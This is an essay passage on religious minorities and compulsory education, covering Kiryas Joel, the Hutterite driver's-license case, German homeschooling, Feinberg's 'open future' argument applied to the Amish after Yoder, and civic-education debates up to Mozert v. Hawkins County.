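Koganzon thinks the schools' critics are especially angry because Hasidic communities accept public money. The *Times* counted more than $1 billion in government funding for Hasidic boys' schools over four years. In an interview for Law & Liberty's *Religious Community and Democratic Education* (2023), she said Americans usually see exemptions as a kind of contract, in which the majority leaves a religious minority alone and the minority supports itself. The Amish keep that bargain, but the Satmar, a large Hasidic group, don't. They live in crowded cities and suburbs, and because a family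 may have eight or ten children, many qualify for food aid and their schools qualify for federal money. Koganzon argues that most religious dissenters today are more like the Satmar than the Amish.

Public money does justify some conditions. If the state pays a school to teach math, it can check whether the school teaches math. But food aid goes to large, poor families of every kind, and nobody suggests that the other recipients should lose part of their religious freedom. The contract also leaves out the child, who has the most at stake, since a boy who can't read English at fourteen is just as badly off whether or not his parents took food stamps.

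Dependence on aid may still be relevant as evidence. Burger found nothing to suggest that people with an Amish education became burdens on society. A state might be able to show that boys who learn little English or math earn less and need more help as adults. But it would have to separate the effects of schooling from those of large families and years of full-time religious study, which also lower incomes.

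### A school district for one sect

The Satmar also differ from the Amish in how they use government. Their rebbe, Joel Teitelbaum, survived the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp and rebuilt his community in Brooklyn. When their neighborhood became crowded, the Satmar bought land in the town of Monroe, north of the city. Failer (1997) recounts in *The Draw and Drawbacks of Religious Enclaves in a Constitutional Democracy* how they broke local rules by dividing single-family houses into apartments and putting schools and bakeries in basements. When the town objected, they formed their own village, Kiryas Joel, which could set its own zoning.

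The village's private schools couldn't afford to teach disabled children properly. Public school teachers came to an annex of the girls' school until a Supreme Court ruling ended this in 1985. Some parents then tried the public schools outside the village, but withdrew their children, citing the "panic, fear and trauma" the children felt among people so different from themselves. In 1989 the state legislature made the village its own school district. The district's only program, for disabled children, taught only secular subjects, put boys and girls in the same classrooms and hired certified teachers who weren't Satmar.

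In *Board of Education of Kiryas Joel v. Grumet* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Souter held that it violated the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that forbids government to favor a religion. The village had formed under a general law that any group of residents could use, but the legislature had created the district by a special act for one sect. Souter saw no assurance that the next group with a similar need would get a district.

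Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought New York had simply accommodated a tiny minority. Four years earlier, in *Smith*, he had told small religions to take their requests to legislatures, and the Satmar had done so successfully. His complaint has some force, but Souter's answer shows the weakness of relying on legislatures, since a group with fewer votes or worse lawyers might have received nothing.

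Abner Greene, a law professor whom Failer discusses, defends the district on grounds of equality. He argues that if mixed communities can run public schools, denying the same power to a community whose members all share one religion makes those members second-class citizens. Failer accepts that democracies have reasons to let such enclaves govern themselves, but she thinks public education is too important to democracy for the state to always defer to them.

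The fairest solution would be a general law that any village could use, and New York tried to write one. State courts struck down two versions because they applied almost nowhere except Kiryas Joel. A third, broader version passed in 1999, and the village's school district survived.

Nomi Stolzenberg and David Myers, who wrote a history of the Satmar village of Kiryas Joel, argue in JTA that American law helps illiberal groups turn private enclaves into governments. Having a village government makes the Satmar a poor fit for partial citizenship, and closer than the Amish to what Swaine has in mind. Someone who falls out with the village's leaders may find that those leaders also influence the officials who decide on his building permit.

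### A photograph on a driver's license

The Hutterites of Alberta, Canada, look much more like ideal partial citizens. They are Anabaptists, like the Amish, and live in farming colonies that hold all property in common. In an earlier case, *Hofer v. Hofer*, this arrangement left expelled members with nothing. Hutterites do drive, however, and members of the Wilson Colony believe the Second Commandment forbids them from willingly having their pictures taken.

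Alberta put photographs on driver's licenses in 1974 but let officials excuse religious objectors. It ended the exemption in 2003. Asper Centre's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* connects the change to an effort to combat identity theft. The province wanted every driver's photo in a database that could detect people applying for a second license under another name. It offered to leave the picture off the Hutterites' licenses if they let officials take one for the database. The Hutterites refused because they believed that being photographed was itself a sin, and instead proposed licenses without photos, marked as not valid for identification.

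Two lower courts sided with the colony, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled four to three for Alberta in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that the rule limited religious freedom. Canada's constitution allows such limits if the government can justify them, and she found that any exemption would leave a gap in the database that a fraudster might exploit. She reasoned that because the colony could hire outside drivers, its members still had a real choice about following their religion.

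Justices Rosalie Abella, Louis LeBel and Morris Fish dissented. Abella noted that the exemption had existed for 29 years without any evidence of harm. More than 700,000 Albertans weren't in the database because they had no license, so it was hard to see why leaving out about 250 Hutterites would be dangerous. She also thought hiring drivers would damage the colony's self-sufficiency, which was part of its religious life.

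The dissenters have the stronger argument. McLachlin assessed the rule mainly as it applied to everyone, and said that a general law need not be tailored to each person's needs. Under the test in *Yoder*, Alberta would have had to justify applying the rule to these 250 people in particular, and it would have struggled. The ruling also shows that a group gains little protection by making few demands on the state. The Hutterites had lived apart and supported themselves, yet the court answered that they could depend on outsiders for transport. They asked for a rehearing, which the court refused in October 2009 without giving reasons, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Top Court Rejects Re-hearing of Alberta Hutterites Photo-ID Case* (2009).

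### Germany and "parallel societies"

Burger wrote that even the separateness of the Amish "exemplifies the diversity we profess to admire and encourage," while German courts have treated separateness as something the state may try to prevent.

Fritz and Marianna Konrad, devout Christians in southwestern Germany, wanted to teach their two children at home. They objected to sex education, to fairy tales with witches and dwarfs, and to violence among pupils. Germany requires children to attend school, with very few exceptions. The courts reasoned that even if children learned as much at home, primary school would better introduce them to the wider society and teach them to live with people who think differently. The constitutional court added that the public has an interest in preventing "parallel societies" based on separate convictions.

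In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the parents' complaint. European countries disagreed about home education, so the court left the choice to each of them and found Germany's reasoning within the range of acceptable views. The Konrads could still teach their religion after school and on weekends. The judges also doubted that children so young could foresee what their parents' choice would mean for them.

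The German rule avoids the unfairness in *Yoder*, since the Amish, the Satmar and the secular commune would all have to send their children to school. It is somewhat less harsh than it sounds, because parents may choose an approved religious school. But "parallel societies" is a vague danger, and nobody had to show that the two Konrad children would grow up hostile to their neighbors. A few families teaching at home are unlikely to divide a country of 80 million people. A more serious test of the argument is a village of many thousands with its own schools and government, where a state could at least look for evidence that separation had made people less willing or able to live with outsiders.

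## The child's right to an open future

The European judges in the Konrads' case touched on the difference between a child and the adult she will become. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had already based an argument on it in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A fourteen-year-old can't yet decide how she will live, but other people can decide so much for her that she has few choices left at eighteen. Feinberg thought this could wrong her even if she never complained, and the Amish were one of his main examples.

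### Rights in trust

Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children both have a right against assault, but only adults have a right to vote or to choose a religion. Children have some rights that most adults lack, such as a claim to food and shelter from the people they depend on. They also have what Feinberg called rights in trust, which are to be "saved for the child until he is an adult" (quoted in Joseph Millum, *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, 2014).

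The argument has five steps:

1. Adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves, such as what to believe and what work to do.
2. A child can't exercise that right yet, but she will normally become an adult who can.
3. Other people can act now in ways that leave the later adult without the choice.
4. If they do, they violate her right in advance, although she was too young to use it when they acted.
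5. Her parents must therefore keep such choices open until she grows up, and if they fail to, the state may step in on her behalf.

Feinberg illustrated the fourth step with the example of a two-month-old baby. Someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate his right to walk down the sidewalk before he could take a step. Similarly, a trustee who gambles away a ten-year-old's inheritance has robbed her, even though she couldn't have used the money until she was eighteen.

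Feinberg did not think a child's present wishes could settle the matter, because adults sometimes have to overrule them to protect what the child may later want to choose. Frieda Yoder's testimony, which was enough for Justice Douglas, would therefore not have been enough for Feinberg.

In *Re-defining an Open Future*, Murdoch (2014) describes a problem that Feinberg raised for his own view. When a grown woman determines her own life, she does so with a self that her parents did much to shape. Her parents can't simply aim at whatever will fulfill her either, because they help create the interests she will find fulfilling. Feinberg answered that even a baby has a temperament and some talents, which parents should respect, and that at each stage the child plays a larger part in shaping the person she becomes.

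This is a believable account of growing up, but it gives little guidance about schools. Lopez (2013) observes in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education* that no child is born with a leaning toward plumbing. A child who likes machinery could go on to an engineering degree or to an Amish machine shop.

### Feinberg's verdict on *Yoder*

Feinberg wrote that an education that makes a child "fit for only one way of life" permanently closes off his other options. An Amish boy might become a pious farmer, but he would find it practically impossible to become an engineer, a doctor or a lawyer. Feinberg thought Chief Justice Burger had been sensitive to the parents' interests but shown very little sensitivity to the child's interest in choosing his own vocation.

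Burger had feared that by requiring two more years of high school, Wisconsin would largely determine the children's religious future. Feinberg objected that the state, if it acted at all, should act so that the children could determine that future themselves. He wanted public education to be as neutral as possible between Amish life and modern commercial life, but admitted that perfect neutrality might be impossible.

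He did not ask the same of parents. He expected them to pass on their values by example and teaching, and Murdoch argues that critics who overlook this make him sound hostile to any religious upbringing. Amish parents could take their children to church, teach them that the world is dangerous and hope that they accept baptism. On Murdoch's reading, the parents would do wrong only if the grown child could no longer choose a different life.

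Despite these arguments, Feinberg accepted the Supreme Court's decision in *Yoder*. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, points out that Feinberg sided with Justice White. Feinberg thought the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child and possibly crucial to the survival of the sect.

Bandman finds this inconsistent with the rest of the essay. He asks how many teenagers who miss ninth and tenth grade ever return for the eleventh and twelfth, which colleges normally expect. If few do, missing those two years could matter a great deal. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as the freedom to choose. He compares the Amish children to Martin, a fourteen-year-old with a cleft palate whose father believed in mental healing and refused to let surgeons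 operate. Martin agreed with his father, but Bandman thinks the boy needed the operation anyway. The comparison is useful on consent, but it exaggerates the harm, because Amish girls who leave school at fourteen can read and are learning the work that the adults around them do.

### As many options as possible, or enough of them

Whether Feinberg contradicted himself depends on how open a future has to be. In some passages he gave the right a maximal reading, in which education should send a young person into the world with "as many open opportunities as possible." Elsewhere his reading was modest, and he complained only that "certain key options" would already be closed.

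Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning leads to the maximal reading, whichever reading Feinberg himself preferred. An adult's right to choose her work covers shepherding as much as surgery. If a child's right is simply the adult's right held in trust, it should cover the same choices, as far as feasible. Protecting only the key options requires a further reason to think they matter more, and Millum finds none in Feinberg's essay.

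The maximal reading has absurd results. Freedom of speech protects people who publish newspapers and broadcast on television, so parents or the state would have to give every eighteen-year-old the means to do both. Even a duty to avoid closing options is too strict. Millum imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes a good job in another city. Her son's new school is adequate, but it offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. He will have fewer options as an adult, but it is hard to believe that she violated his rights. In another example, a father turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, although the sect offering it admits only people baptized as babies. She can never join, but few people would blame him.

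Most philosophers who use Feinberg's phrase therefore intend the modest reading. Allen Buchanan and his colleagues, whom Millum quotes, say that parents must leave a child able to pursue a "reasonable range" of opportunities and to deliberate critically about them. On this reading, Feinberg could agree with White without contradicting himself if eight grades of school leave an Amish child with a reasonable range of opportunities.

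### A girl who leaves school at fourteen

Sharon Garber finished eighth grade in Reno County, Kansas, in May 1964. That September she enrolled in a correspondence high school in Chicago and earned high grades. In 1965 Kansas stopped excusing children who had completed eighth grade from school, and local Amish families founded the Harmony school, which Sharon joined in October. An Amish farmer with eight grades of schooling taught its classes one morning a week. On the other four days the pupils studied at home for one hour and did practical work for five.

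Kansas prosecuted Sharon's father, and the Supreme Court of Kansas upheld his $5 fine in *State v. Garber* (1966). State law required continuous attendance at a real school, with about thirty hours a week under a teacher, so the court held that it did not matter whether Sharon's lessons were just as good. It added that how long a child should attend school is not a religious question. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case in *Garber v. Kansas* (1967).

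What Sharon was learning mattered more for her options at eighteen than where she learned it. A girl with high grades in high school courses is much better placed than one who has spent the same years only cooking and gardening. Kansas law treated the two alike, so the judges had no reason to ask what Sharon was learning.

The second girl is the harder case. Suppose she leaves school at fourteen able to read, write and do arithmetic, learns to run a household, and does no more academic work. At eighteen she decides that she wants a different occupation. Suppose also that she needs two years to pass a high school equivalency test and learn enough algebra and science for college. With the usual length of American training programs, her prospects look like this:

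| What she wants to do | Years of study from age 18 | Her age at the end | Age of someone who finished high school at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a bakery or a furniture shop | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Nursing, with a two-year degree | 4 | 22 | 20 |
| Engineering | 6 | 24 | 22 |
| Medicine, with the shortest residency | 13 | 31 | 29 |

The two years of catching up are an assumption. A quick student might need one, and a woman who has to work full time to pay her rent might need four. But none of these occupations is closed to her for good, so Feinberg's word "irrevocably" is too strong for most of his examples. She would have a much harder time if she changed her mind at twenty-six, after taking a baptismal vow and with three children at home.

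Some careers are closed by eighteen, but two more years of ordinary classes from age fourteen would rarely have kept them open. Ballet dancers and concert pianists, for example, usually start training as small children. White's ballet dancer and Douglas's pianist are therefore poor examples, and Douglas's oceanographer is a better one.

The table also leaves out a loss that may be larger than the delay, because it is based on the assumption that the girl knows at eighteen what she wants. If she has never studied chemistry, she may never find out that she would have loved it, and she can't look for an occupation she has barely heard of.

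A girl who grows up in a nearby town and decides at eighteen that she wants to be Amish has a similar problem. She doesn't speak the German dialect that Amish children learn at home. She can't drive a buggy or run a house without grid power, and her schools have rewarded her for standing out. She could learn most of the practical skills in a few years, but she still wouldn't have grown up in the community or have dozens of cousins there to help if her barn burned down. She could ask to join the church, but its members would probably always see her as an outsider. In some ways her upbringing has closed off Amish life more firmly than the other girl's upbringing closed off a career in medicine.

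### Every upbringing closes something

The philosopher Claudia Mills made this sort of point against Feinberg in 2003. She thinks raising a child neutrally is so unachievable that parents shouldn't even try to approximate it. Lopez recounts her example of a boy who samples a different creed every week. His parents mean to keep every religion open to him, but he never experiences belonging to one. Music has the same problem, because a child who learns one instrument well has to give up most of the others. Mills thinks music lessons are valuable mainly because they enrich the child's life now, and much less because they keep possible careers open.

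In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, Mianna Lotz (2006) defended Feinberg, replying that an option can have been open even if the person never took it up, and that parents can do some good by moving closer to neutrality without reaching it. Her own version of the duty is modest. Millum quotes her as saying that parents should help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and develop their child's capacity to seek information and think independently. She thinks atheist parents, for instance, should not stop a child who wants to attend a church meeting.

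Lopez doesn't share Lotz's enthusiasm for open futures, but he agrees that Mills went too far. Mills herself says that options are open or closed by degrees. If so, one upbringing can be more open than another, and it makes sense to aim for a more open one.

Mills argues well against the maximal reading, which would favor the weekly tour of churches over a settled religious life. Her argument is much weaker against the modest reading. All parents close some options, but that doesn't mean a child who never learns to read loses as little as one who never learns the cello.

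Lopez objects that a person lives only one life, so it makes no sense to add up the value of all the other lives they might have lived. He writes that if he had been shot dead at eighteen, the world would not have lost a chief executive and a poet and a spy. He thinks what matters is whether people can use their abilities, and that Amish life is rich enough for that. Someone with a mechanical mind might make an excellent blacksmith, and someone suited to the law might become a preacher.

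He is right that Feinberg's picture of nothing but farming was too narrow. But the preacher is a poor example, because the Amish ordain only men and choose among the nominees by lot. A girl with a gift for argument cannot get the post, and even her brother has only a small chance. Teaching in an Amish school may be the nearest thing open to her. Options are also useful because nobody can tell when a girl is fourteen which life will suit her, and she is more likely to find a good one if she has several to choose from.

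### Two sets of options

An ordinary upbringing adds many options but takes away some that Amish life offers. Nobody can combine a career in Chicago with life in a community where everyone shares a faith, a language and a discipline, and where relatives live a buggy ride away. A defender of the maximal reading might say that mainstream society offers more, since it has thousands of occupations and hundreds of churches while the Amish have a few dozen trades and one church, but that larger set does not include all the Amish options.

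Deciding which set of options is larger requires choosing how to count them. Cardiology and dermatology could count as two options or one. Weighing options by their importance requires deciding what is important in life, and the Amish disagree with most of their neighbors about that. An article in Philosophy Now similarly argues that Feinberg takes the value of autonomy and diversity for granted. From an Amish point of view, exposure to diversity could lead to moral compromise. So a state that tries to maximize children's options is taking sides about how to live, though it may be right to do so.

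On the modest reading, we can ask the narrower question of how much of Amish life a child would lose by learning more, without ranking the two sets. Studying algebra and biology until she is sixteen doesn't make a girl forget the dialect she has spoken since infancy, particularly if she studies in an Amish schoolroom. She can still drive a buggy, and she gains a quicker route into nursing or engineering.

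The Amish may answer that some of these girls will learn to want something else, and they may well be right. But a young woman who could have been baptized and chose not to has declined the option rather than lost it. She would lose it only if so many others declined that no community remained for her to join.

### Amish adults also choose

Kyla Ebels-Duggan points out in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing* that Amish parents succeed only if their children come to live by Amish values of their own accord. If autonomy means living by values one endorses, a contented Amish woman of forty has as much of it as anyone.

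Feinberg must therefore want something more, and Ebels-Duggan takes him to mean that a young person should be able to seriously imagine other ways of life for herself. But good parents deliberately rule out some ways of life. They raise a child so that she couldn't seriously consider a life of complete selfishness, for example, and few people would think this wrongs her. Which possibilities parents should leave open depends on which questions they regard as settled. Many parents regard the value of honesty as settled but leave religion open, while Amish parents regard both as settled.

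Ebels-Duggan therefore concludes that Feinberg is telling Amish parents that their view of the good life is mistaken, since they regard their way of life as uniquely valuable and he regards it as one of several good ones. On her account, he isn't offering them an alternative to teaching one view of the good life. She doesn't claim that this rules out state intervention, but she thinks a state that intervenes must admit it is imposing part of a rival view, rather than claim merely to be protecting the child's autonomy.

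Ebels-Duggan is persuasive about live possibilities, since a school that tried to make city life appealing to Amish teenagers would be arguing with their parents. Skills are different, because a girl can master chemistry while remaining certain that God wants her on a farm. Ebels-Duggan anticipates this reply and rightly says that somebody still has to choose which skills to teach, but the choice is less controversial than she suggests. Written English, mathematics and some knowledge of health are useful in nearly any life, and an Amish woman who keeps the books for a furniture shop needs written English and mathematics every day.

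The state still contradicts the Amish on one point, since it assumes that people should be able to leave a life they no longer believe in. The Amish can't easily reject that assumption altogether, because their ancestors died for the principle that only people old enough to choose should be baptized, and a vow means less if the person taking it had nowhere else to go.

### From the adult's right to the child's

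Millum's main objection is that Feinberg never shows how such a broad right for children follows from the rights of adults. He thinks the example of the baby's legs is misleading because cutting them off would violate the baby's right against mutilation even if the baby were never going to walk. The baby also loses a capacity, whereas the disputes about schooling are mostly about skills and options. Children may have a claim to develop the ability to choose without having a claim to any particular set of options, just as adults have a right to own property without being entitled to a house.

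He also thinks the argument from autonomy is invalid. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't autonomous yet, so she has made no autonomous decisions for others to respect.

This second argument is less convincing than the first. The pen example shows that a later refusal doesn't cancel permission someone has actually given, but the child has given no permission. People can also wrong someone who isn't yet in a position to hold the right. A man who hides a bomb with a twenty-year timer in a school wrongs the pupils it kills, even if none of them had been born when he set it. The gambling trustee is guilty for a similar reason. So Feinberg's third and fourth steps can survive this argument.

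Feinberg has trouble saying what the child's trust contains. A trustee can read in the deed how much money a child is due, but an adult's freedom of occupation doesn't specify what she should have been given as a child. It forbids others to stop her from becoming an engineer without obliging anyone to have taught her calculus. A defender could reply that freedom of occupation is of little use to a woman who is trained for nothing. Millum accepts this, and thinks it would support a sensible, moderate duty to leave children a good enough set of options. But then we have to work out which options people deserve before we know what the right protects, whereas Feinberg had seemed to offer a way to start with the right and derive the options from it.

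Millum's reasoning also implies that Amish parents do not violate a right in trust just by raising a daughter to love Amish life, because adults have no right against other people's attempts to persuade them by fair means. Parents would wrong her if they brainwashed her until she couldn't think for herself, because that would damage her capacity to choose.

Despite these gaps, the argument has spread well beyond Amish schools. In her own *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, Dena Davis (1997) extended it from *Yoder* to questions such as cochlear implants for deaf children, and she has applied it elsewhere to genetic choices. Others have used it against parents who select an embryo because it will be deaf, an argument that Tubig (2023) reconsiders in *Is a deaf future an "Open" future?* The argument is harder to apply to embryos, because a hearing embryo would have become a different child,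 whereas an Amish girl is the same person whether or not she attends tenth grade.

Millum later went further, arguing in *No right to an open future* (2025) that there is no distinctive right of this kind. In his view, the child's interests or other, uncontroversial rights can support whatever is sound in the claims made for it, and the phrase only hides the considerations that matter.

### Two more years of school

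These objections defeat the maximal reading but not the modest one. The modest reading is a claim about children's interests, and it depends less on adults' autonomy rights than Feinberg supposed. A child has a strong interest in learning things that are useful in most lives and take a long time to learn later, and parents need a good reason to withhold them. People can accept this whether or not they call it a right to an open future.

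The child's right to an open future supports some more education for Amish teenagers, but not compulsory attendance at an ordinary high school. Sharon Garber's correspondence courses should have satisfied a state concerned with her options. The Harmony school alone might have been enough, depending on what its pupils learned in their hour of study a day. A state could find out by testing them at sixteen. The Amish vocational school that Justice Heffernan suggested would also meet the state's concern.

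Feinberg gave in to White too easily, perhaps because he accepted the Court's choice between two years of conventional high school and none. His concern about the sect's survival also looks weaker now that the Amish population is doubling about every twenty years and more than 90 percent of its young people stay. If generations are about twenty-five years apart, each is roughly 2.4 times the size of the one before, so the population would shrink only if the share who stay fell below about 40 percent. Two years of high school would be very unlikely to end the Amish as a people, though a small settlement like New Glarus could still collapse after losing a few families.

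The benefit to the children is moderate too. For a girl who already reads well, two more years of study might save a year or two later and introduce her to subjects she would otherwise never meet. That justifies a light requirement, but probably not jailing her father. Where the law requires school until eighteen, children miss more years, so the case for requiring something in their place is stronger. It is stronger still for a Hasidic boy who reaches thirteen unable to read English well, because he would have to make up much of elementary school before starting on the rest.

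## Whether the state may require education for citizenship and independent judgment

A state could want an Amish girl to have two more years of school even if they would do nothing for her career, because at eighteen she will be able to vote, and her vote will help decide which laws her neighbors live under. Feinberg wanted to protect the choices a child would later make for herself, but the citizenship argument concerns what other people can fairly expect of her, so it applies even to a girl who is certain to stay on the farm.

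### Future voters

The philosopher Richard Arneson and the political theorist Ian Shapiro used this argument against *Yoder* in *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom* (1996). They regard parents as trustees, who have authority over children for the children's sake and not as part of their own religious freedom. They also argue that every child needs to learn to judge public arguments, because voters make choices that bind everyone else. In their view, the state may require this education if parents won't provide it. Burger's praise for the Amish as law-abiding and self-supporting doesn't show that their children learn to judge public arguments.

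Few people today would say that parents own their children, but calling parents trustees doesn't fully settle what they may decide. An Amish father who keeps his daughter out of high school to save her soul also believes he is acting for her sake. In his later book *Democratic Justice*, Shapiro lets parents decide what is best for a child, while the state guarantees her basic interests, including the ability to manage in a modern economy and a democracy. But according to The American Prospect (2001), he rejects the idea that justice is simply whatever the majority decides.

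The state's weakest premise is that more school makes better citizens. People with more schooling do tend to hold democratic values more firmly, but the legal scholar Tyll van Geel suspects that people who stay in school were already inclined to hold them. Nomi Stolzenberg (1993), in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, reviews his evidence and finds it inconclusive. She assumes that school has some effect on pupils' values, though not enough to outweigh their families' influence. That seems reasonable, but it is a weak justification for prosecuting a father who keeps his children out of ninth and tenth grade.

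American states don't test voters, and they have good reason not to, since Southern states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from the polls. It may also seem unfair, then, to hold Amish teenagers to a standard that no adult has to meet. But the absence of a test for adults can also favor Arneson and Shapiro's argument, because if a democracy can't demand any knowledge from adults, childhood is its only chance to insist that people learn something about governing.

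Amy Gutmann, another political theorist, gave the argument its best-known form in *Democratic Education* (1987). She holds that a democracy must teach each generation to deliberate, and that neither parents nor officials may use schooling to keep children from thinking about other ways of life. In a 1995 essay she added that nobody can neatly separate lessons in citizenship from lessons in independent judgment. For example, a girl who learns to ask whether a candidate's promises make sense can ask the same about a sermon.

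She is probably right about some pupils, although many people argue fiercely about politics and never question their religion. The more pupils she is right about, the more reason the Amish have to fear a civics class. Some philosophers openly accept that consequence. Schinkel (2010) describes a group, including Meira Levinson, who would make autonomy a compulsory aim of every school, public or private, religious or not. Rita Koganzon objected in a talk that under such a rule children "can't choose to adopt many seriously religious ways of life" (Juicy Ecumenism's *Religious Education*, 2021). "Can't" is too strong, since many people raised to question their beliefs end up devout, but a faith they chose after comparing several may differ from the one their parents hoped to pass on.

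### One law for everyone

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British philosopher Brian Barry made a different argument against most exemptions. If the reasons for a law are strong, he argued, it should apply to everyone, and if they are too weak to justify applying it to a minority, the state should usually repeal it. He did not think a law was unfair just because it burdens believers more than others, since every law burdens some people more than others. A speed limit is harder on people who love driving fast, but nobody calls it unfair for that reason.

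On Barry's reasoning, Wisconsin had two defensible choices in 1972. If ninth and tenth grade matter to children, the state should have required them for everyone, including the Amish. Otherwise, it should have let any fourteen-year-old leave school, including the child of the secular parent whom Burger refused to protect.

Good reasons for a law often apply more strongly in some cases than in others, but Barry's dilemma depends on their applying equally in all. South Carolina could pay Adell Sherbert her unemployment benefits and lose almost nothing, and Barry accepted a few exemptions on practical grounds. His argument is stronger for schooling than for most laws, because a school-leaving age is meant to protect each child, not just to achieve an overall result. But an Amish boy who leaves school goes straight into several years of supervised training, while a dropout in Milwaukee may have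 no job or training to go to. A legislature could reasonably treat the two differently, provided it gave the same terms to a secular commune that trained its teenagers equally well.

### Galston's two liberalisms

William Galston, a political theorist who worked in the Clinton White House, thinks critics of *Yoder* rely on only half of the liberal tradition. *Two Concepts of Liberalism in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence* summarizes his distinction between two kinds of liberalism. One is based on autonomy, which involves a commitment to "sustained rational examination of self, others, and social practices." The other is based on diversity and aims to let people who disagree deeply live together in peace. *After Autonomy*, a review of Galston's work, treats diversity as the older idea, which autonomy displaced only during the Enlightenment.

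Galston prefers diversity because he is a value pluralist. He believes there are many genuine goods and no single correct way to rank them. A life of obedience within a faith can therefore be a good one, even if the person living it never examines it. A state that makes everyone examine their lives promotes one good way to live at the expense of others. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* notes that liberals who think like this tend to support a parent's right to withdraw a child from state schooling, and that they disagree with autonomy liberals on cases like *Yoder*.

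Galston would still let the state protect children's lives and require the basic knowledge that people need to take part in the economy and in politics. Chandran Kukathas would give communities much more freedom, letting them raise children almost entirely as they like so long as members may leave.

In a review of Galston's *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Leslie Green points out that Galston explains value pluralism but doesn't defend it. A bigger difficulty is that even if there are many good ways to live, it doesn't follow that a father may decide which of them his daughter hears about. Galston needs a further premise, that passing on a faith is part of the parents' own freedom. The premise is plausible, since many parents would say that raising their children is the most important thing they ever do. But Arneson and Shapiro deny it when they call parents trustees, and much of the disagreement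 between the two sides is about whether it is true.

### The Hawkins County readers

In the fall of 1983, Vicki Frost of Hawkins County, Tennessee, opened her daughter's sixth-grade reader and found "A Visit to Mars," a story about telepathy. Frost, a born-again Christian, objected to any teaching about telepathy. She eventually spent more than 200 hours reviewing the textbook series and sorted her objections into seventeen categories, including evolution, magic, pacifism and women in nontraditional roles. She and other parents asked the schools to let their children use a different book.

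At first several schools agreed, and the children worked from an older reader in the library or an office. In November the school board voted unanimously to make the series compulsory. Schools briefly suspended children who refused to read it, and police arrested Frost when she came to take her daughter out of reading class. Seven families sued. They offered to teach reading at home and have their children take the same state tests as everyone else.

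In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), three Sixth Circuit judges reversed a federal trial judge who had ordered the schools to excuse the children and awarded the families $51,531. Each of the three wrote an opinion.

Chief Judge Pierce Lively held that the schools had only exposed the children to ideas, without making them profess a belief or perform an act their religion forbade. Pupils could answer any question about a story by citing the Bible. He distinguished *Yoder* because the Amish wanted to keep their teenagers out of high school, whereas these parents wanted their children to acquire every skill that modern life requires. He also wrote that a public school may teach civil tolerance, which he described as "live and let live," but not religious tolerance, the view that all religions are equally good roads to God.

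Judge Danny Boggs thought the distinction between exposure and conduct was unsound. Until the 1960s the Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books, and a Catholic who read one committed a mortal sin. A school that made a Catholic child read Hobbes would have required a forbidden act. Frost believed her religion forbade this series, and Boggs thought the court should not decide that her belief was too odd to count. He still voted for the board, because he read Supreme Court precedent as leaving the curriculum to school boards unless they establish a religion.

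Judge Cornelia Kennedy agreed with Lively but added that the schools would win even if they had burdened the families' religion. She reasoned that children need to discuss hard moral questions to become citizens, and witnesses had testified that they could learn to do so only by reading and debating such stories in class. She also found that excusing some children would be disruptive, because teachers used the readers all day in the first four grades and would have had to check each lesson against Frost's long list of objections.

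Boggs was right about the burden. Kennedy came closer to the real issue, but Tennessee's laws undercut her argument. The state did not regulate textbooks in church schools, and it set no curriculum for children taught at home by their parents. Hugh LaFollette (1989), in *Freedom of Religion and Children*, noticed that the compelling state interest she described apparently covered only pupils in public schools. If critical reading is essential to citizenship, a child in a church school needs it as much as Frost's daughter did.

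The board's policy also undermined its civic purpose. Most of the children left for Christian schools, home lessons or other counties, where they met fewer people unlike themselves. One boy came back because his family couldn't afford anything else. At oral argument the board said it was better for everyone if such children stayed out of the public schools. The board could have excused them for an hour in the upper grades, where reading had its own period, and kept them among their classmates for the rest of the day. After *Mahmoud*, parents like these would have a much better chance of winning.

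### Is exposure neutral?

The county superintendent had sworn that "exposure to something does not constitute teaching" it. Stolzenberg thinks he was wrong and that the parents noticed something the judges missed. When a book describes several religions and doesn't say which is true, it treats them all as opinions. A child who grows up reading such books may keep her parents' religion, but she will come to see it as the view her family happens to hold. Stolzenberg contrasts this with "the faith that is innocent of alternatives." For parents who want their children to have that innocence, the books do harm even if no child leaves the church.

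One passage the parents objected to came from Anne Frank's diary. Anne urges her friend Peter to have some religion and doesn't say it has to be any particular one. Frost took this to imply that the choice of religion doesn't matter much, though most readers would find it generous. A teacher who passed over the passage without comment would have left that implication unchallenged.

The complaint predates American fundamentalism. In *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, Stephen Macedo compares it to the objection that John Hughes, New York's Catholic bishop, made in 1840 to schoolbooks that described the city's religions living peacefully together. Hughes feared that Catholic children would start to think of religion as a matter of choice.

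Macedo, a political theorist who defends civic education, concedes that the school readers made it harder for the Mozert parents to pass on their beliefs, but he denies that this gives them a right to have their children excused. He argues that a liberal democracy can't last unless its citizens support its institutions and respect the equal rights of people with other faiths. Schools have to help form such citizens, which requires teaching children about people of other faiths. This will be harder for some faiths to accept than others, which he considers a legitimate result of living under a liberal constitution.

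Macedo treats Stolzenberg as an advocate for the parents, but her own conclusion is less settled. She argues that liberals and their main philosophical rivals all treat values as subjective, which is what the parents objected to, so none of them can give the parents an adequate answer. Macedo's reply is still a good one for people who accept democracy and want it to continue. It needs to justify the rule only to them and doesn't have to satisfy the parents about whether values are subjective.

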